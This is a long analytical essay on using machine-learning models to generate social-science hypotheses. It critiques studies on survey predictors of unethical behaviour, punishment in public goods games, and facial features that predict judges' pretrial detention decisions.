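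## Survey answers: optimism and the justification of unethical behaviour

Survey researchers cannot assign people a religion or an outlook on life, so the features they work with correlate with one another and with things nobody measured. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate Novel Hypotheses*, Sheetal, Feng and Savani (2020) nevertheless used a large survey to find a hypothesis about what would stop people from hoarding goods and ignoring social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Past research gave no clear answer, so they turned to the World Values Survey, which covers nearly 100 countries. They trained a deep neural network to predict, from a respondent's answers to 708 items, whether that person considered unethical behaviour justifiable.

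Optimism about the future of humanity was one of the top predictors of whether people justified unethical behaviour, and optimists were less inclined to do so. The researchers then ran two preregistered studies of US residents, recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. A correlational study of 218 people found a similar link. In an experiment with 294 people, those who read an optimistic text about the pandemic were less willing to justify hoarding and breaking distancing rules than those who read a pessimistic one.

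*A deep learning model identifies emphasis on hard work* (Sheetal, Chaudhury and Savani, 2022) states that optimism had made people more willing to behave unethically, but the title and abstract of the original article both report the opposite. The original article also has a *Corrigendum* (Sheetal, Feng and Savani, 2021), so anyone reusing the article's figures should take them from the corrected version.

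### How the network ranked the answers

The 2022 paper reused the 2020 data with a method its authors call "virtually identical", so it shows how the ranking works. The data contain answers from 336,306 people, collected between 1981 and 2014. The researchers filled in missing answers with estimates, removed the labels for country and year, trained the network on about 90% of the respondents and tested its accuracy on the rest. They calculated each item's permutation importance on the training respondents, so an item could also score well because the network had memorised chance patterns in those data.

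According to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry *World Values Survey 1995-1998, Wave 3* (IHSN, 2021), interviewers asked people which of two statements came closer to their own views, that humanity has a bright future or that it has a bleak one. Of those with a valid answer, 53.9% chose the bright future and 45.8% the bleak one.

The way the researchers prepared such questions makes the item's rank hard to interpret. In the 2022 paper, they gave each possible answer to some questions its own yes-or-no column. *Need a hypothesis?*, a newspaper article (Carey, 2021), reported that belief in a bright future and belief in a bleak one both appeared in the top ten, which would be explained if the researchers did the same with this question in 2020. The two columns would be almost mirror images, so shuffling only one would leave about half of the respondents believing in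 both futures or in neither. As in the simulations, these impossible cases could raise the item's rank, while splitting its importance between two columns with nearly the same information could lower it.

Missing answers add another difficulty. In the 1995–98 wave, about a quarter of respondents had no valid answer to this question, mostly because they did not know or were not asked. If the researchers estimated the missing answers from each person's other answers, as is usual, the optimism column also contains information about, say, religion or trust, and some of its importance comes from that information.

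### Choosing one predictor out of ten

According to Carey, the other top predictors included views on religion, views on crime and confidence in political leadership. With the bright and bleak futures counted as one question, the researchers had eight other predictors in the top ten to choose from. Savani told Carey that they made their choice because they wanted "something we could manipulate, in a study", and something that applied to the situation at the time.

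These reasons are sensible, since few people change their religion during an online study, whereas a short text may well change their mood about the future. But the reasons came from the researchers, and the model only supplied a shortlist. The experiment therefore cannot show that optimism matters more than religion or confidence in leaders, and it tests only a small part of what the network found.

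A longer shortlist also makes a chance success more likely. If none of the nine predictors had any effect and a team tested them one after another, each at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one positive result would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Nothing suggests that Sheetal, Feng and Savani worked this way, but preregistration does not by itself prevent it, because it fixes the analysis of each study without limiting how many hypotheses a team tries.

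A better test of the method would run the same correlational study on all nine predictors and on nine that the network ranked near the bottom. If the studies of the top nine succeeded much more often, that would be some evidence that the ranking is useful. With a single success, readers cannot tell whether the network found a good hypothesis or whether many of the 708 items would have done as well.

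Researchers can also move more directly from a model to an experiment by predicting the behaviour they care about. Van Lissa, Stroebe and colleagues (2022), in *Using machine learning to identify important predictors of COVID-19 infection prevention behaviors*, surveyed 56,072 people in 28 countries between March and May 2020 about precautions such as washing their hands and avoiding crowds. A random forest with 115 candidate predictors accounted for 52% of the variation in these behaviours in a separate test sample. The two most important predictors concerned injunctive norms, which are beliefs about how people ought to behave.

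Interpreting that ranking does not require extrapolating from general ethics to the pandemic. But it is unsurprising that people who think everyone should take precautions report taking them. Researchers usually learn little from a predictor that almost restates the outcome, even though it will usually rank high, so there is a case for looking further down the list, as Sheetal, Feng and Savani did.

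### From humanity's future to the pandemic

The survey item concerns the future of humanity, while the experiment changed what people read about COVID-19. Carey describes the two texts and says both were accurate. In the pessimistic one, China had contained the virus, but only with severe measures and some luck, and the north-eastern United States faced a second wave that might be worse than the first. In the optimistic one, China and other nations had contained their outbreaks entirely, vaccines were on the way, and lockdowns and other measures had worked well.

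These texts differ in more than optimism. Reading that lockdowns have worked gives people a reason to keep their distance, even if they think humanity is doomed. Reading that a worse wave may be coming gives them a practical reason to stock up on groceries, and may make hoarding easier to excuse. Either effect could produce the published result even if people's ethics were unrelated to their view of humanity.

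The comparison also doesn't show which text affected people's answers. Half of the participants read the pessimistic text and half read the optimistic one, so no group read a neutral one. The optimistic text may have made people stricter, as the article's title implies, or the pessimistic text may have made them more lenient. A government would need to know which before deciding whether to spread good news.

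If the experiment had failed, the result would have been little evidence against the hypothesis from the survey, because the researchers could reasonably have replied that news about one disease does not change how people see humanity's future, or that people judge hoarding in an emergency differently from ordinary dishonesty. The experiment's success therefore gives the hypothesis only weak support.

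A more direct experiment would have people read about humanity's long-term prospects, with no mention of the pandemic, and then ask them about the unethical acts from the survey. Another could separate the effects of the optimistic text's two claims by telling some readers that distancing works but the outlook is bleak, and others that the outlook is good but distancing has made little difference.

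The two sample sizes set a rough lower limit on the effects that the studies could report as significant. At the usual 5% level, a correlation among 218 people has to reach about 0.13, and a difference between two groups of 147 has to reach about 0.23 standard deviations. If the true effect is smaller than that, only samples that happen to exaggerate it will give a significant result, and a replication of the same size will probably fail.

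Independent evidence on the narrower claim about optimism and pandemic rules points in the same direction but is weak. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* (2022), a study with about 3,900 participants, tested the prediction that people who were optimistic about the handling of the pandemic would comply less with infection-control measures. Instead, optimists were slightly more likely to say that they would comply. Optimism accounted for only about 2% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. The study does not replicate the experiment, because it did not manipulate participants' optimism, and people who already trusted the measures may have been more optimistic for that reason. Outside experts told Carey that the original finding needed replication and more evidence before it could guide national policy.

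### The same network applied to hard work

Sheetal, Chaudhury and Savani retrained the network to predict whether people want more equal incomes or larger income differences as incentives. For respondents who were not in the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with their answers.

The top five predictors were all opinions about politics or the economy, such as whether the government should own more businesses. The survey asks these questions close to the one about incomes, which may partly explain their rank. Of the next five, two concerned religion and three concerned work, for example whether hard work brings success. The researchers chose hard work. The ranking supported this choice better than it had supported optimism, because an oddity in the wording or coding of one question is unlikely to affect three questions in different parts of the survey.

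The order of the items is less certain. The published scores are 2.547 for the top item, 2.473 for the second and 2.458 for the tenth. They look more like the total error after each item is shuffled than the rise in error the paper describes, because a network that accounts for only about a fifth of the variation is unlikely to produce ten rises that large. Either way, the scores for the sixth to tenth items differ by less than 0.002 and the table gives no margin of error, so another training run might well reorder them.

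The researchers then asked 394 people born in the United States to respond to ten statements. One group read statements in praise of hard work, such as "most people who work hard have a good chance of succeeding", and the other group read opposing statements. The answer scale had six options for agreeing and only one for disagreeing, to nudge people into endorsing the statements they read. Afterwards, the group that had endorsed hard work was less disturbed by statistics on inequality, for example that the three richest men in the country own more than the poorer half of the population.

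This manipulation is much closer to the survey items than the pandemic texts were, although being disturbed by a statistic is not quite the same as wanting incomes to be more equal. The effect was small. The published rank sums imply that a random member of the group that read a text against hard work was more disturbed than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

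A further experiment with 200 people, intended as confirmation, has a problem with its signs. The paper labels the outcome as support for inequality, yet people who considered the economic system fair scored lower on it, as did people who favoured hierarchy between groups. Those results make sense if the outcome was again how disturbed people felt. But then the coefficient of +7.59 for the hard-work group means that praise of hard work made people more disturbed, the opposite of the hypothesis. The cause may be just a coding error in the table. The analysis also controlled for attitudes measured after the manipulation, which the manipulation could have changed. This experiment should not count as confirmation until someone determines the correct sign from the data, which the researchers have posted online.

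### Predicting a country's score from its residents

In the conference poster *Using Deep Learning to Generate Hypotheses across Multiple Levels of Analysis*, Sheetal, Degefe and colleagues (2022) looked for the values behind national innovation. A seminar abstract on the same work, *Using Machine Learning to Generate Novel Insights*, gives more detail. A network predicted the innovation scores of 86 countries from 846 survey items, and for new respondents its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.95. Among the predictors new to the literature, the most important was pride in the country's long history. In two laboratory experiments, people became more creative when they were made prouder of that history, even after the researchers controlled for general pride.

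The network could reach a correlation of 0.95 through leakage, which is easier than learning how values relate to innovation. Individual respondents have no innovation score, so the researchers have to give everyone from the same country the same number. If some Swedes are in the training set and others in the test set, the network can identify a person as Swedish from their answers and return the number it learned for Swedes. It needs to learn nothing about innovation beyond the 86 countries' numbers.

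Models can accurately predict a person's country from their survey answers. Sheetal, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *What values best distinguish the world's cultures?*, trained a network that predicted the nationality of new respondents with 90% accuracy from 594 items in the World Values Survey. In a separate study, *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) used one wave of the same survey to train models to predict which of two countries a person came from. These models classified 95.5% of people correctly on average when one of the countries was the United States, and 97.8% when one was China.

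A short calculation shows how far recognition alone could go. Suppose a network only guesses each person's country and returns that country's score. If 90% of its guesses are right and the wrong ones fall on unrelated countries, its predictions will correlate at about 0.90 with the true scores. Wrong guesses are more likely to fall on similar countries. If the scores of those countries correlate at 0.5 with the right ones, the overall correlation is

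0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The innovation network used different items, so the match with its published accuracy is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.95 is not evidence of a link between values and innovation. Researchers could check this by replacing each country's innovation score with a random number and retraining the network. If the correlation for new respondents stayed near 0.95, the network's ability to recognise countries would be enough to explain it.

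The seminar abstract describes the test cases as new respondents and does not mention new countries. Sheetal, Ma and Infurna (2024) describe the procedure explicitly in a later study with the same kind of design, *Psychological Predictors of Socioeconomic Resilience Amidst the Covid-19 Pandemic*. They predicted how quickly activities such as flights, office work and cinema visits recovered in different countries. They assigned each respondent the recovery figures for that person's country, then randomly split the respondents, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. With more than a thousand respondents per country on average, every country was bound to have respondents in both sets, so the network was not tested on any new countries.

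For unseen respondents, the correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. The researchers argue that if economic or structural factors, rather than cultural values, had mainly determined recovery, their models could not have explained most of the differences between countries. That does not follow, because a network that recognises countries can reproduce any number attached to them, whatever caused it.

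In one of the researchers' own checks, a network with only the top 45 items explained 64% of the variation in overall recovery among unseen respondents, and a network with only the other 510 items explained 71%. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the items, but the same result would be expected if a respondent's country can be inferred from any large set of answers.

The data contain little information about the outcome, despite the large number of respondents. The analysis of overall recovery included 42,677 people but only 26 countries, so there were at most 26 different scores. If researchers averaged each of the 555 items by country and correlated the averages with 26 random numbers, they should expect about 28 items to give a significant result at the 5% level by chance.

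A fair test would train the network on 85 countries, predict the score of the remaining one, and repeat this until each country had been left out once. Because neighbours such as Sweden and Norway have similar values and wealth, the researchers should also try leaving out whole regions. Accuracy would probably fall a long way, but whatever remained would show that the network had found a pattern that applies to other countries.

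The optimism study has a milder version of the problem. Removing the labels for country and year does not remove the information, because the country and, to a lesser extent, the date can be inferred from the answers. *A machine learning model of cultural change* (Sheetal and Savani, 2021) predicted which of seven survey waves a person had taken part in with a balanced accuracy of 77%. The item about humanity may therefore have ranked high partly because optimistic countries or decades also had stricter attitudes. But people in the same country differ in what they find justifiable, so recognising the country could give the network only an average. Differences between countries also cannot explain the correlation in the study of 218 US residents.

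In the innovation study, the model's ability to recognise countries affects the importance scores as well as the accuracy. An item can rank high because it separates, say, Egypt from Estonia, even if it has nothing to do with innovation. The researchers could check for this by comparing the ranking with that of a network trained only to name the country. If pride in a long history came near the top of both lists, its rank in the innovation model would be weak evidence of a link to innovation.

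The leakage does not undermine the experiments on pride, because they do not depend on the network's accuracy. The experiments support the claim that feeling proud of their country's history makes individuals more creative for a while. Across countries, though, wealth or good universities could raise both pride and innovation, or people could be proud because their country has long been inventive. To test whether pride makes countries more innovative, researchers would need to follow countries with similar wealth and education over time and see whether innovation rises after pride does.

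## Group games: when punishment helps cooperation

Unlike survey researchers, experimenters who study laboratory games can set the features themselves by choosing each game's rules. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They trained models to predict how much a group earns when its members can punish one another, and used the models to study when punishment does more good than harm.

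In a public goods game, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and the experimenter doubles the fund. Each player ends up with 40 coins if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only half a coin for each coin they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 50 coins and the others with 30 each.

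Now suppose players can also pay to punish one another, and each coin spent takes three coins from the target. If each contributor spends two coins on punishing the free rider, the free rider ends up with 32 coins, less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing. But the group has lost 24 coins, 6 that the punishers spent and 18 that they took from the free rider. If the free rider then starts contributing in full, the group earns 20 more coins each round and makes up the loss within two rounds. If the game ends sooner, or the free rider takes revenge, punishment leaves the group poorer.

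### The dispute over punishment

Experiments by Fehr and Gächter around 2000 showed that people contribute more when they can punish free riders. Later experiments, such as those by Dreber and colleagues in 2008, found that the costs of punishing could outweigh the gains. Other researchers found that the balance depended on the number of rounds, the size of the group or whether players could talk. More than 2,500 papers have been written on punishment in these games, according to the MIT Sloan press release *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) call it well known that punishment often fails to improve efficiency.

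Most of these experiments varied one or two rules and kept the rest fixed, but the fixed rules differed between laboratories. If punishment helps four players over ten rounds in one laboratory and hurts five players over six rounds in another, nobody can tell which difference is responsible.

### Fourteen rules at once

Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game together.

| Feature | Values |
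|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Game length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Players know the number of rounds | yes or no |
| Contribution type | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Contribution framing | coins start with the player (opt-in) or in the fund (opt-out) |
| Return to each player per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 coins |
| Chat window | yes or no |
| Players see each other's earnings | yes or no |
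| Players see who punished or rewarded whom | yes or no |
| Punishment available | yes or no |
| Rewards available | yes or no |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Coins taken per coin spent on punishing | 1 to 4 |
| Coins given per coin spent on rewarding | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The researchers ran each combination as a pair of games, one with punishment and one without. Across 360 conditions, 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions. The researchers used 320 conditions for training, spread evenly over the possible combinations and run once each. For testing, they drew 20 new pairs (40 conditions) at random from the same ranges and ran each condition 8 to 12 times. They registered the test conditions before collecting the data. After they excluded games with too few players or technical faults, 150 complete pairs remained for training.

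They compared games using normalized efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. In the example above, the group earns 80 coins in the first case and 160 in the second. With one free rider it earns 140, so its normalized efficiency is (140 − 80) ÷ (160 − 80), or 0.75. Punishment leaves the group with 116 coins, which lowers its normalized efficiency to 0.45.

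On average, both sides of the dispute were right. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' coins in the training games and from 74% to 82% in the test games. It also lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 in the training games and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the test games, but the drop in the test games narrowly missed statistical significance.

The averages hide large differences between games. The published range, from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction, comes from the training games, which the researchers had to sort into 20 clusters of similar designs because they had run each condition only once. The 44% reduction comes from a cluster of just 13 games, and its standard error is so large that the true effect could be zero. The test games provide better evidence. In those games, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 29% (from 0.63 to 0.81) and lowered it by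 as much as 44% (from 0.72 to 0.40). But only about 37% of the variation among the 20 test estimates reflects real differences between designs. The rest is sampling error, so the true extremes are probably closer together.

### How well the models predicted new games

The models predicted a group's efficiency with punishment from the rules of the game and the efficiency of groups that played it without punishment. Efficiency means earnings as a percentage of what full cooperation would bring. The researchers fitted five models, calculated three simple baselines, and asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions for the 20 test designs. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, and R² measures the improvement over predicting the average efficiency from the training data for every game.

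| Prediction | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.52 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 5.22 | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 5.40 | 0.33 |
| Neural network | 5.80 | 0.23 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.33 | 0.08 |
| Average of the laypeople | 6.44 | 0.05 |
| Average of the academics | 6.53 | 0.02 |
| Same efficiency in every game | 6.61 | 0 |
| Same punishment effect in every game | 6.79 | −0.06 |
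| No punishment effect | 7.13 | −0.16 |

The winner, the elastic net, is a linear regression that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise. This one included the product of every pair of features, so the effect of one rule could depend on another. None of the 553 people did better individually, though the best layperson came very close.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. Only six of the 53 academics were recruited because they had written papers on public goods games, the researchers paid none of them, and the median prediction took about half a minute. With 20 test designs, the 95% confidence interval for the elastic net's advantage over the academics' average runs from −0.10 to 3.71 points, which just includes zero.

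The elastic net was also not the obvious choice beforehand. In cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, it ranked third of the five models, all of which had errors between 12.5 and 13.2. Errors were larger in cross-validation because each result came from a single group. Alsobay and colleagues registered every model's predictions before collecting the human forecasts, so they could not tune the models to beat the forecasters. But they chose which model to interpret by its performance on 20 designs, and a different model might have performed best on another 20.

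### What the elastic net relied on

Shuffling the chat feature across the test designs increased the elastic net's error by 60%, making the model less accurate than predicting the same efficiency for every game. Contribution framing had the next largest effect (18%), followed by contribution type, game length (11.5%), the visibility of other players' earnings and the availability of rewards (4.6%). The number of coins taken per coin spent on punishing hardly mattered.

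Alsobay and colleagues conclude that communication is about three times as important as any other feature, though that ratio depends on the measure. The 60% increase in root mean squared error for communication is a 156% increase in squared error, compared with 39% for framing, so on that scale communication is four times as important. But in a simple linear model, the squared error rises with the square of a feature's weight, so the effect of communication would be only about twice that of framing.

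SHAP values, which show the direction of each feature's contribution, were consistently positive for chat, rewards and a higher return per coin, although the return had little effect on the model's accuracy. For other features, the direction depended on the rest of the game. Longer games raised predicted efficiency only when players could chat, and by less when they could see each other's earnings. Opt-out framing raised predicted efficiency when players could contribute any amount, but lowered it when they had to give all or nothing. Visible earnings made the positive effect of opt-out framing smaller and the negative effect larger.

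An elastic net with products of pairs almost had to produce the last pattern, which seems to involve three features. Suppose opt-out adds 4 points with free contributions and subtracts 2 with all-or-nothing contributions, and that visible earnings change the effect of opt-out by −1. The effects become 3 and −3, so one shrinks and the other grows. In this kind of model, visibility has to shift both effects by the same amount. Testing whether the shifts are really equal would take more data than 150 pairs of games and a model that allows products of three features.

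Chat also ranked first in the other four models, and the directions of the effects were broadly similar, but the order of the remaining features varied. So the evidence that communication predicts efficiency is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking of the other features. The error bars on the importance scores do not reflect this uncertainty, because they cover only the randomness of the shuffling and not the choice of model or test designs. The abstract of the journal version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), no longer lists rewards among the most important factors.

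### What random assignment changes

Alsobay and colleagues assigned participants to games at random and set the rules independently of one another. This removes ordinary confounders and nearly eliminates the correlations that distorted importance scores in the simulations. If changing a rule changes the average outcome, the rule caused the change, so a rule's importance score is closer to a causal claim than a survey answer's score is.

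One pair of features, group size and the return per coin, is still correlated. A group of two needs a return of at least 0.5 per coin to keep the fund from shrinking, whereas a group of 20 needs only 0.05. Shuffling the return therefore creates some games that make no sense, such as a two-player game in which contributing destroys money.

A larger difficulty is that one input, the efficiency of the groups without punishment, is an outcome rather than a rule of the game. In the training data it came from a single group per condition, so it depended heavily on luck. If chat raised efficiency by 10 points in every game, with or without punishment, it would have no influence on what punishment achieves. A model given the efficiency of a typical group without punishment would then not need chat as an input. But when the model is given only one group's efficiency, chat would improve its estimate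 and so get a high importance score. The score for communication may therefore partly measure how much chat helps cooperation in general. Training a model to predict the difference in efficiency between the two games in each pair would be a more direct way to learn what makes punishment work.

A feature's importance also depends on the range of values that the researchers chose. If each additional round has the same effect, varying the number of rounds from 1 to 30 produces about nine times the variance of varying it from 1 to 10, so shuffling the feature adds about nine times as much to the squared error. Similarly, the finding that the strength of punishment hardly matters applies only to penalties of 1 to 4 coins per coin spent. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have overfitted this feature. Every game gave players 20 coins a round, worth about 7 cents, so we can't tell from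 this experiment whether higher stakes would change how people punish.

The participants were also similar in all games. Most came from the recruitment site Prolific and lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Earlier research found that the effects of punishment differ considerably between societies. Alsobay and colleagues expect their models would predict less accurately if the population varied as well as the rules.

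### New hypotheses and how to test them

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chat helps groups agree on what counts as fair and on whom to punish, so that players don't all punish one free rider while another goes unpunished. Over many rounds, this agreement could make punishment rare, which would explain why longer games help only when players can talk. Letting players see each other's earnings might undermine the agreement, either because they see that free riders do better or because they can identify and retaliate against those who punished them. The framing result remains unexplained.

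Another hypothesis could be that groups with chat and generous rewards may sometimes find a better strategy than contributing or punishing. It comes from a game that the researchers excluded, in which 15 players used the chat to agree that everyone would spend all their coins on rewarding one another in each round. They reached an efficiency of 27, where 1 is full cooperation. Excluding the game was reasonable, since one such value would dominate any average.

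No separate experiment on the interactions appears to have been published. The held-out games tested the elastic net's predictions as a whole, and Alsobay and colleagues describe everything beyond the preregistered parts as exploratory. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, but to see how well language models simulate human players.

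A direct test of the claim about game length would need eight conditions, covering every combination of short or long games, chat or no chat, and punishment or no punishment. It would also need many groups, because normalized efficiency had a standard deviation of about 0.22 across groups in the test games. With 40 groups per condition, or 320 in total, researchers could reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.28 or more, which is larger than most of the punishment effects in the data.

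### Large designs and the choice of dimensions

Alsobay and colleagues used integrative experiment design, an approach described in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024). Researchers list the dimensions along which experiments on a question could differ, test a large sample of the possible combinations, and judge theories by how well they predict the results of untested ones. They include every result, whether or not it is statistically significant, so they avoid the problem of unpublished null results that affects meta-analyses.

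Almaatouq and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a study by Baribault and colleagues on cues meant to influence people without their noticing. Baribault and colleagues varied 16 details of the procedure across nearly 5,000 small experiments and found an effect only where people could consciously see the cue. A single experiment with one set of details could easily have missed this.

One large experiment may cost less than many papers on the same question. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical paper costs about $100,000 in labour and only about $1,000 in data collection. Hundreds of papers would then cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas a single experiment with ten times their combined data might cost $1 million to run.

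Critics are more concerned about where the dimensions come from. Gollwitzer and Prager (2024) argue in *Getting lost in an infinite design space is no solution* that setting up such a space may be uninformative, inefficient or even impossible, and they prefer experiments that distinguish sharply between rival theories. *Sampling complex social and behavioral phenomena* (2024) points to the limits of taking dimensions from earlier research, and Musslick and colleagues warn that the approach may be "prematurely exploitative", settling on one kind of experiment too soon. Even a sympathetic commentator, Vandekerckhove (2024), thinks in *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise* that researchers need a theory before they can make experiments comparable.

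In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), Almaatouq and colleagues answer that the list of dimensions can change. If two experiments with the same coordinates give different results, a dimension is missing, and if a dimension makes no difference, researchers can drop it. They also accept that the most accurate theories may be too complicated to feel like explanations, but say accuracy should come first.

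This reply works better for dropping dimensions than for adding them. Punishment strength was a poor predictor, which is a reason to study it less, at least within the range tested. But a mismatch between two experiments shows only that something is missing, and researchers still have to think of what it might be. The chat window raises the same problem. Players can use it to make promises, issue threats, agree on a target or get to know each other, and the experiment records all of these as one yes-or-no feature. Researchers would have to restrict what players can say to find out which of these uses makes punishment worthwhile, and they need a theory of cooperation to decide which restrictions to try.

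## Mug shots: what in a face sways a judge

The researchers who studied punishment games chose their 14 features before they collected any data. A list of the features in a photograph of a face could go on indefinitely, so Ludwig and Mullainathan used photographs to demonstrate their procedure for generating hypotheses. They trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial, then used artificial faces to show people what the network relied on. This led to two hypotheses, that judges are more likely to release defendants who look well groomed and those who have heavy faces. Both features predict detention in photographs that were not used to train the network. The evidence is stronger for heavy faces, but nobody appears to have tested either feature in a real courtroom.

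### Who stays in jail

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait is typically two to four months. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The sheriff's website listed 81,166 arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. After removing unusable cases, they trained their models on 22,696 arrests, used 9,604 others for their main results and set aside 19,009. They put all of a person's arrests in the same set so that the network could not score well just by recognising people, whereas the innovation network could score well by recognising countries. They analysed the set-aside arrests, which include those from the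 final six months, only after a journal had accepted the article, and the core findings were similar.

In the main results, 23.3% of defendants stayed in jail, but not always because a judge ordered it. The researchers counted defendants as released only if they left without bail or paid it within three days, so someone who was offered bail and could not raise the money counts as detained. The outcome that the network predicts depends partly on an official's decision and partly on the defendant's finances, which complicates the claim about grooming.

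The network does not predict whether a defendant is a criminal, an idea Ludwig and Mullainathan reject as long-discredited phrenology. The website Calling Bullshit criticises an algorithm that picked out the faces of convicted criminals in a Chinese data set with 90% accuracy. It explains that if judges and jurors are biased against certain faces, such an algorithm may learn which faces get people convicted. That possibility undermines the claim that the algorithm can detect criminals, but Ludwig and Mullainathan are studying the officials' bias itself.

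### What the photograph predicts

One model predicts the judge's decision from the written records, such as the charge and previous convictions, and a neural network predicts it from the pixels of the mug shot alone. The two combined have a 0.780 chance of ranking a random detained defendant above a random released one. The network alone has a 0.625 chance, and guessing would give 0.5. The network alone therefore achieves about 45% of the combined improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). Measured by R², its share is only about 27%, because it accounts for 3% of the variation in decisions and the two models together account for 11%.

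The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the photograph than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap was 10.2 points between men and women, and 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

Some of what sways a judge was bound to be familiar, since judges can see a defendant's gender, age and race. Ludwig and Mullainathan took these from the records and paid online workers to rate each face for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, which earlier research had linked to how people judge one another. To account for anything else people already sense about who goes to jail, they showed other participants pairs of real mug shots, paid them five cents for each correct guess about which defendant the judge had detained, and told them the answer after each pair.

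The participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Controlling for their guesses and all the known features only slightly weakened the link between the network's prediction and detention. A prediction 10 points higher went with a detention rate 7.0 points higher without the controls and 6.2 points higher with them.

Comparing participants' guesses with the network's score understates how well people do relative to the network. The faces in each pair had the same gender and race and a similar age, so participants could not use those differences, whereas the network's score of 0.625 comes partly from telling men from women. A fairer comparison would test the network on the same pairs.

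### Whether the face signals risk

Judges might be right to use the face, in the narrow sense that it could signal a real risk of rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with a rough calculation. Take two groups of defendants whose photographs give predictions 10 points apart. Their detention rates differ by 6.96 points. In the same data, a 10-point difference in the risk of rearrest, as predicted by a separate model, goes with a 6.10-point difference in detention. If judges used faces only as a sign of that risk, the two groups' rearrest rates would have to differ by

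10 × 6.96 ÷ 6.10 = 11.4 points

Among released defendants, the difference was 6.1 points, so the face does predict rearrest, but only about half as strongly as would justify the judges' decisions. Nobody can observe how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but to make up the shortfall, the face would have to predict rearrest nearly five times as strongly among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

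The calculation assumes that judges respond about as strongly to the risk they perceive in court as to the risk in the model. If they respond nearly twice as strongly, the discrepancy disappears. The data also contain no usable record of missed court dates, so the calculation leaves out the risk of flight, which judges are also supposed to consider. It is therefore unclear whether judges are mistaken, but the search for features does not depend on the answer.

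### How to alter a face without destroying it

Researchers usually explain an image classifier with a saliency map. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. A saliency map also doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so if it highlights the jaw, readers still don't know whether a wider jaw raises or lowers the prediction.

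Comparing real photographs has the opposite problem, because any two people differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention. So the researchers compared morphs of the same face.

The obvious way to make one is to follow the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the change in the prediction when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. If *x* is the image, *r*(*x*) the predicted probability of detention and η a small step size, the altered image is

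*x*′ = *x* + η∇*r*(*x*)

This raises the prediction but makes the image unrealistic. In a real photograph, pixels vary together. A longer beard, for example, darkens thousands of neighbouring pixels at once. The gradient adjusts each pixel for its effect on the prediction, whether or not the result fits its neighbours. Dell and Rambachan describe the problem geometrically, with faces occupying a thin surface within the space of all possible images and almost every direction leading off it. When Ludwig and Mullainathan followed the gradient for age, the predicted age changed, but the image no longer looked like a real face.

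Their solution was a generative model, which produces new images resembling those it was trained on. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers *z* into an image *g*(*z*). The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real mug shots and learns to tell them apart. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic faces to pass. Once training is complete, researchers can follow the gradient through the list of numbers instead of the pixels:

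*z*′ = *z* + η∇*r*(*g*(*z*))

After each step the generator turns the new list into an image, so the result still looks like a face.

As a simplified example, suppose the generator had only two numbers, beard length and face width. If each unit of beard length raised the prediction by 3 points and each unit of face width lowered it by 1 point, the steepest upward step would lengthen the beard by three units for every unit it narrowed the face. The morph would change both features, but most people would probably mention the beard, so the procedure needs a second round to find weaker features.

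The generator also limits what the procedure can discover. If the generator cannot draw scars, no morph will contain one, even if scars strongly affect judges' decisions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked the method on age, where they knew the right answer. They showed participants pairs of faces morphed to look older or younger, said only that the faces differed in some hidden respect, and gave feedback after each guess. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So people can recognise a familiar, highly visible trait in the morphs. The check is less informative about traits people have no ready word for, which a search for new hypotheses is meant to find.

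### "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced"

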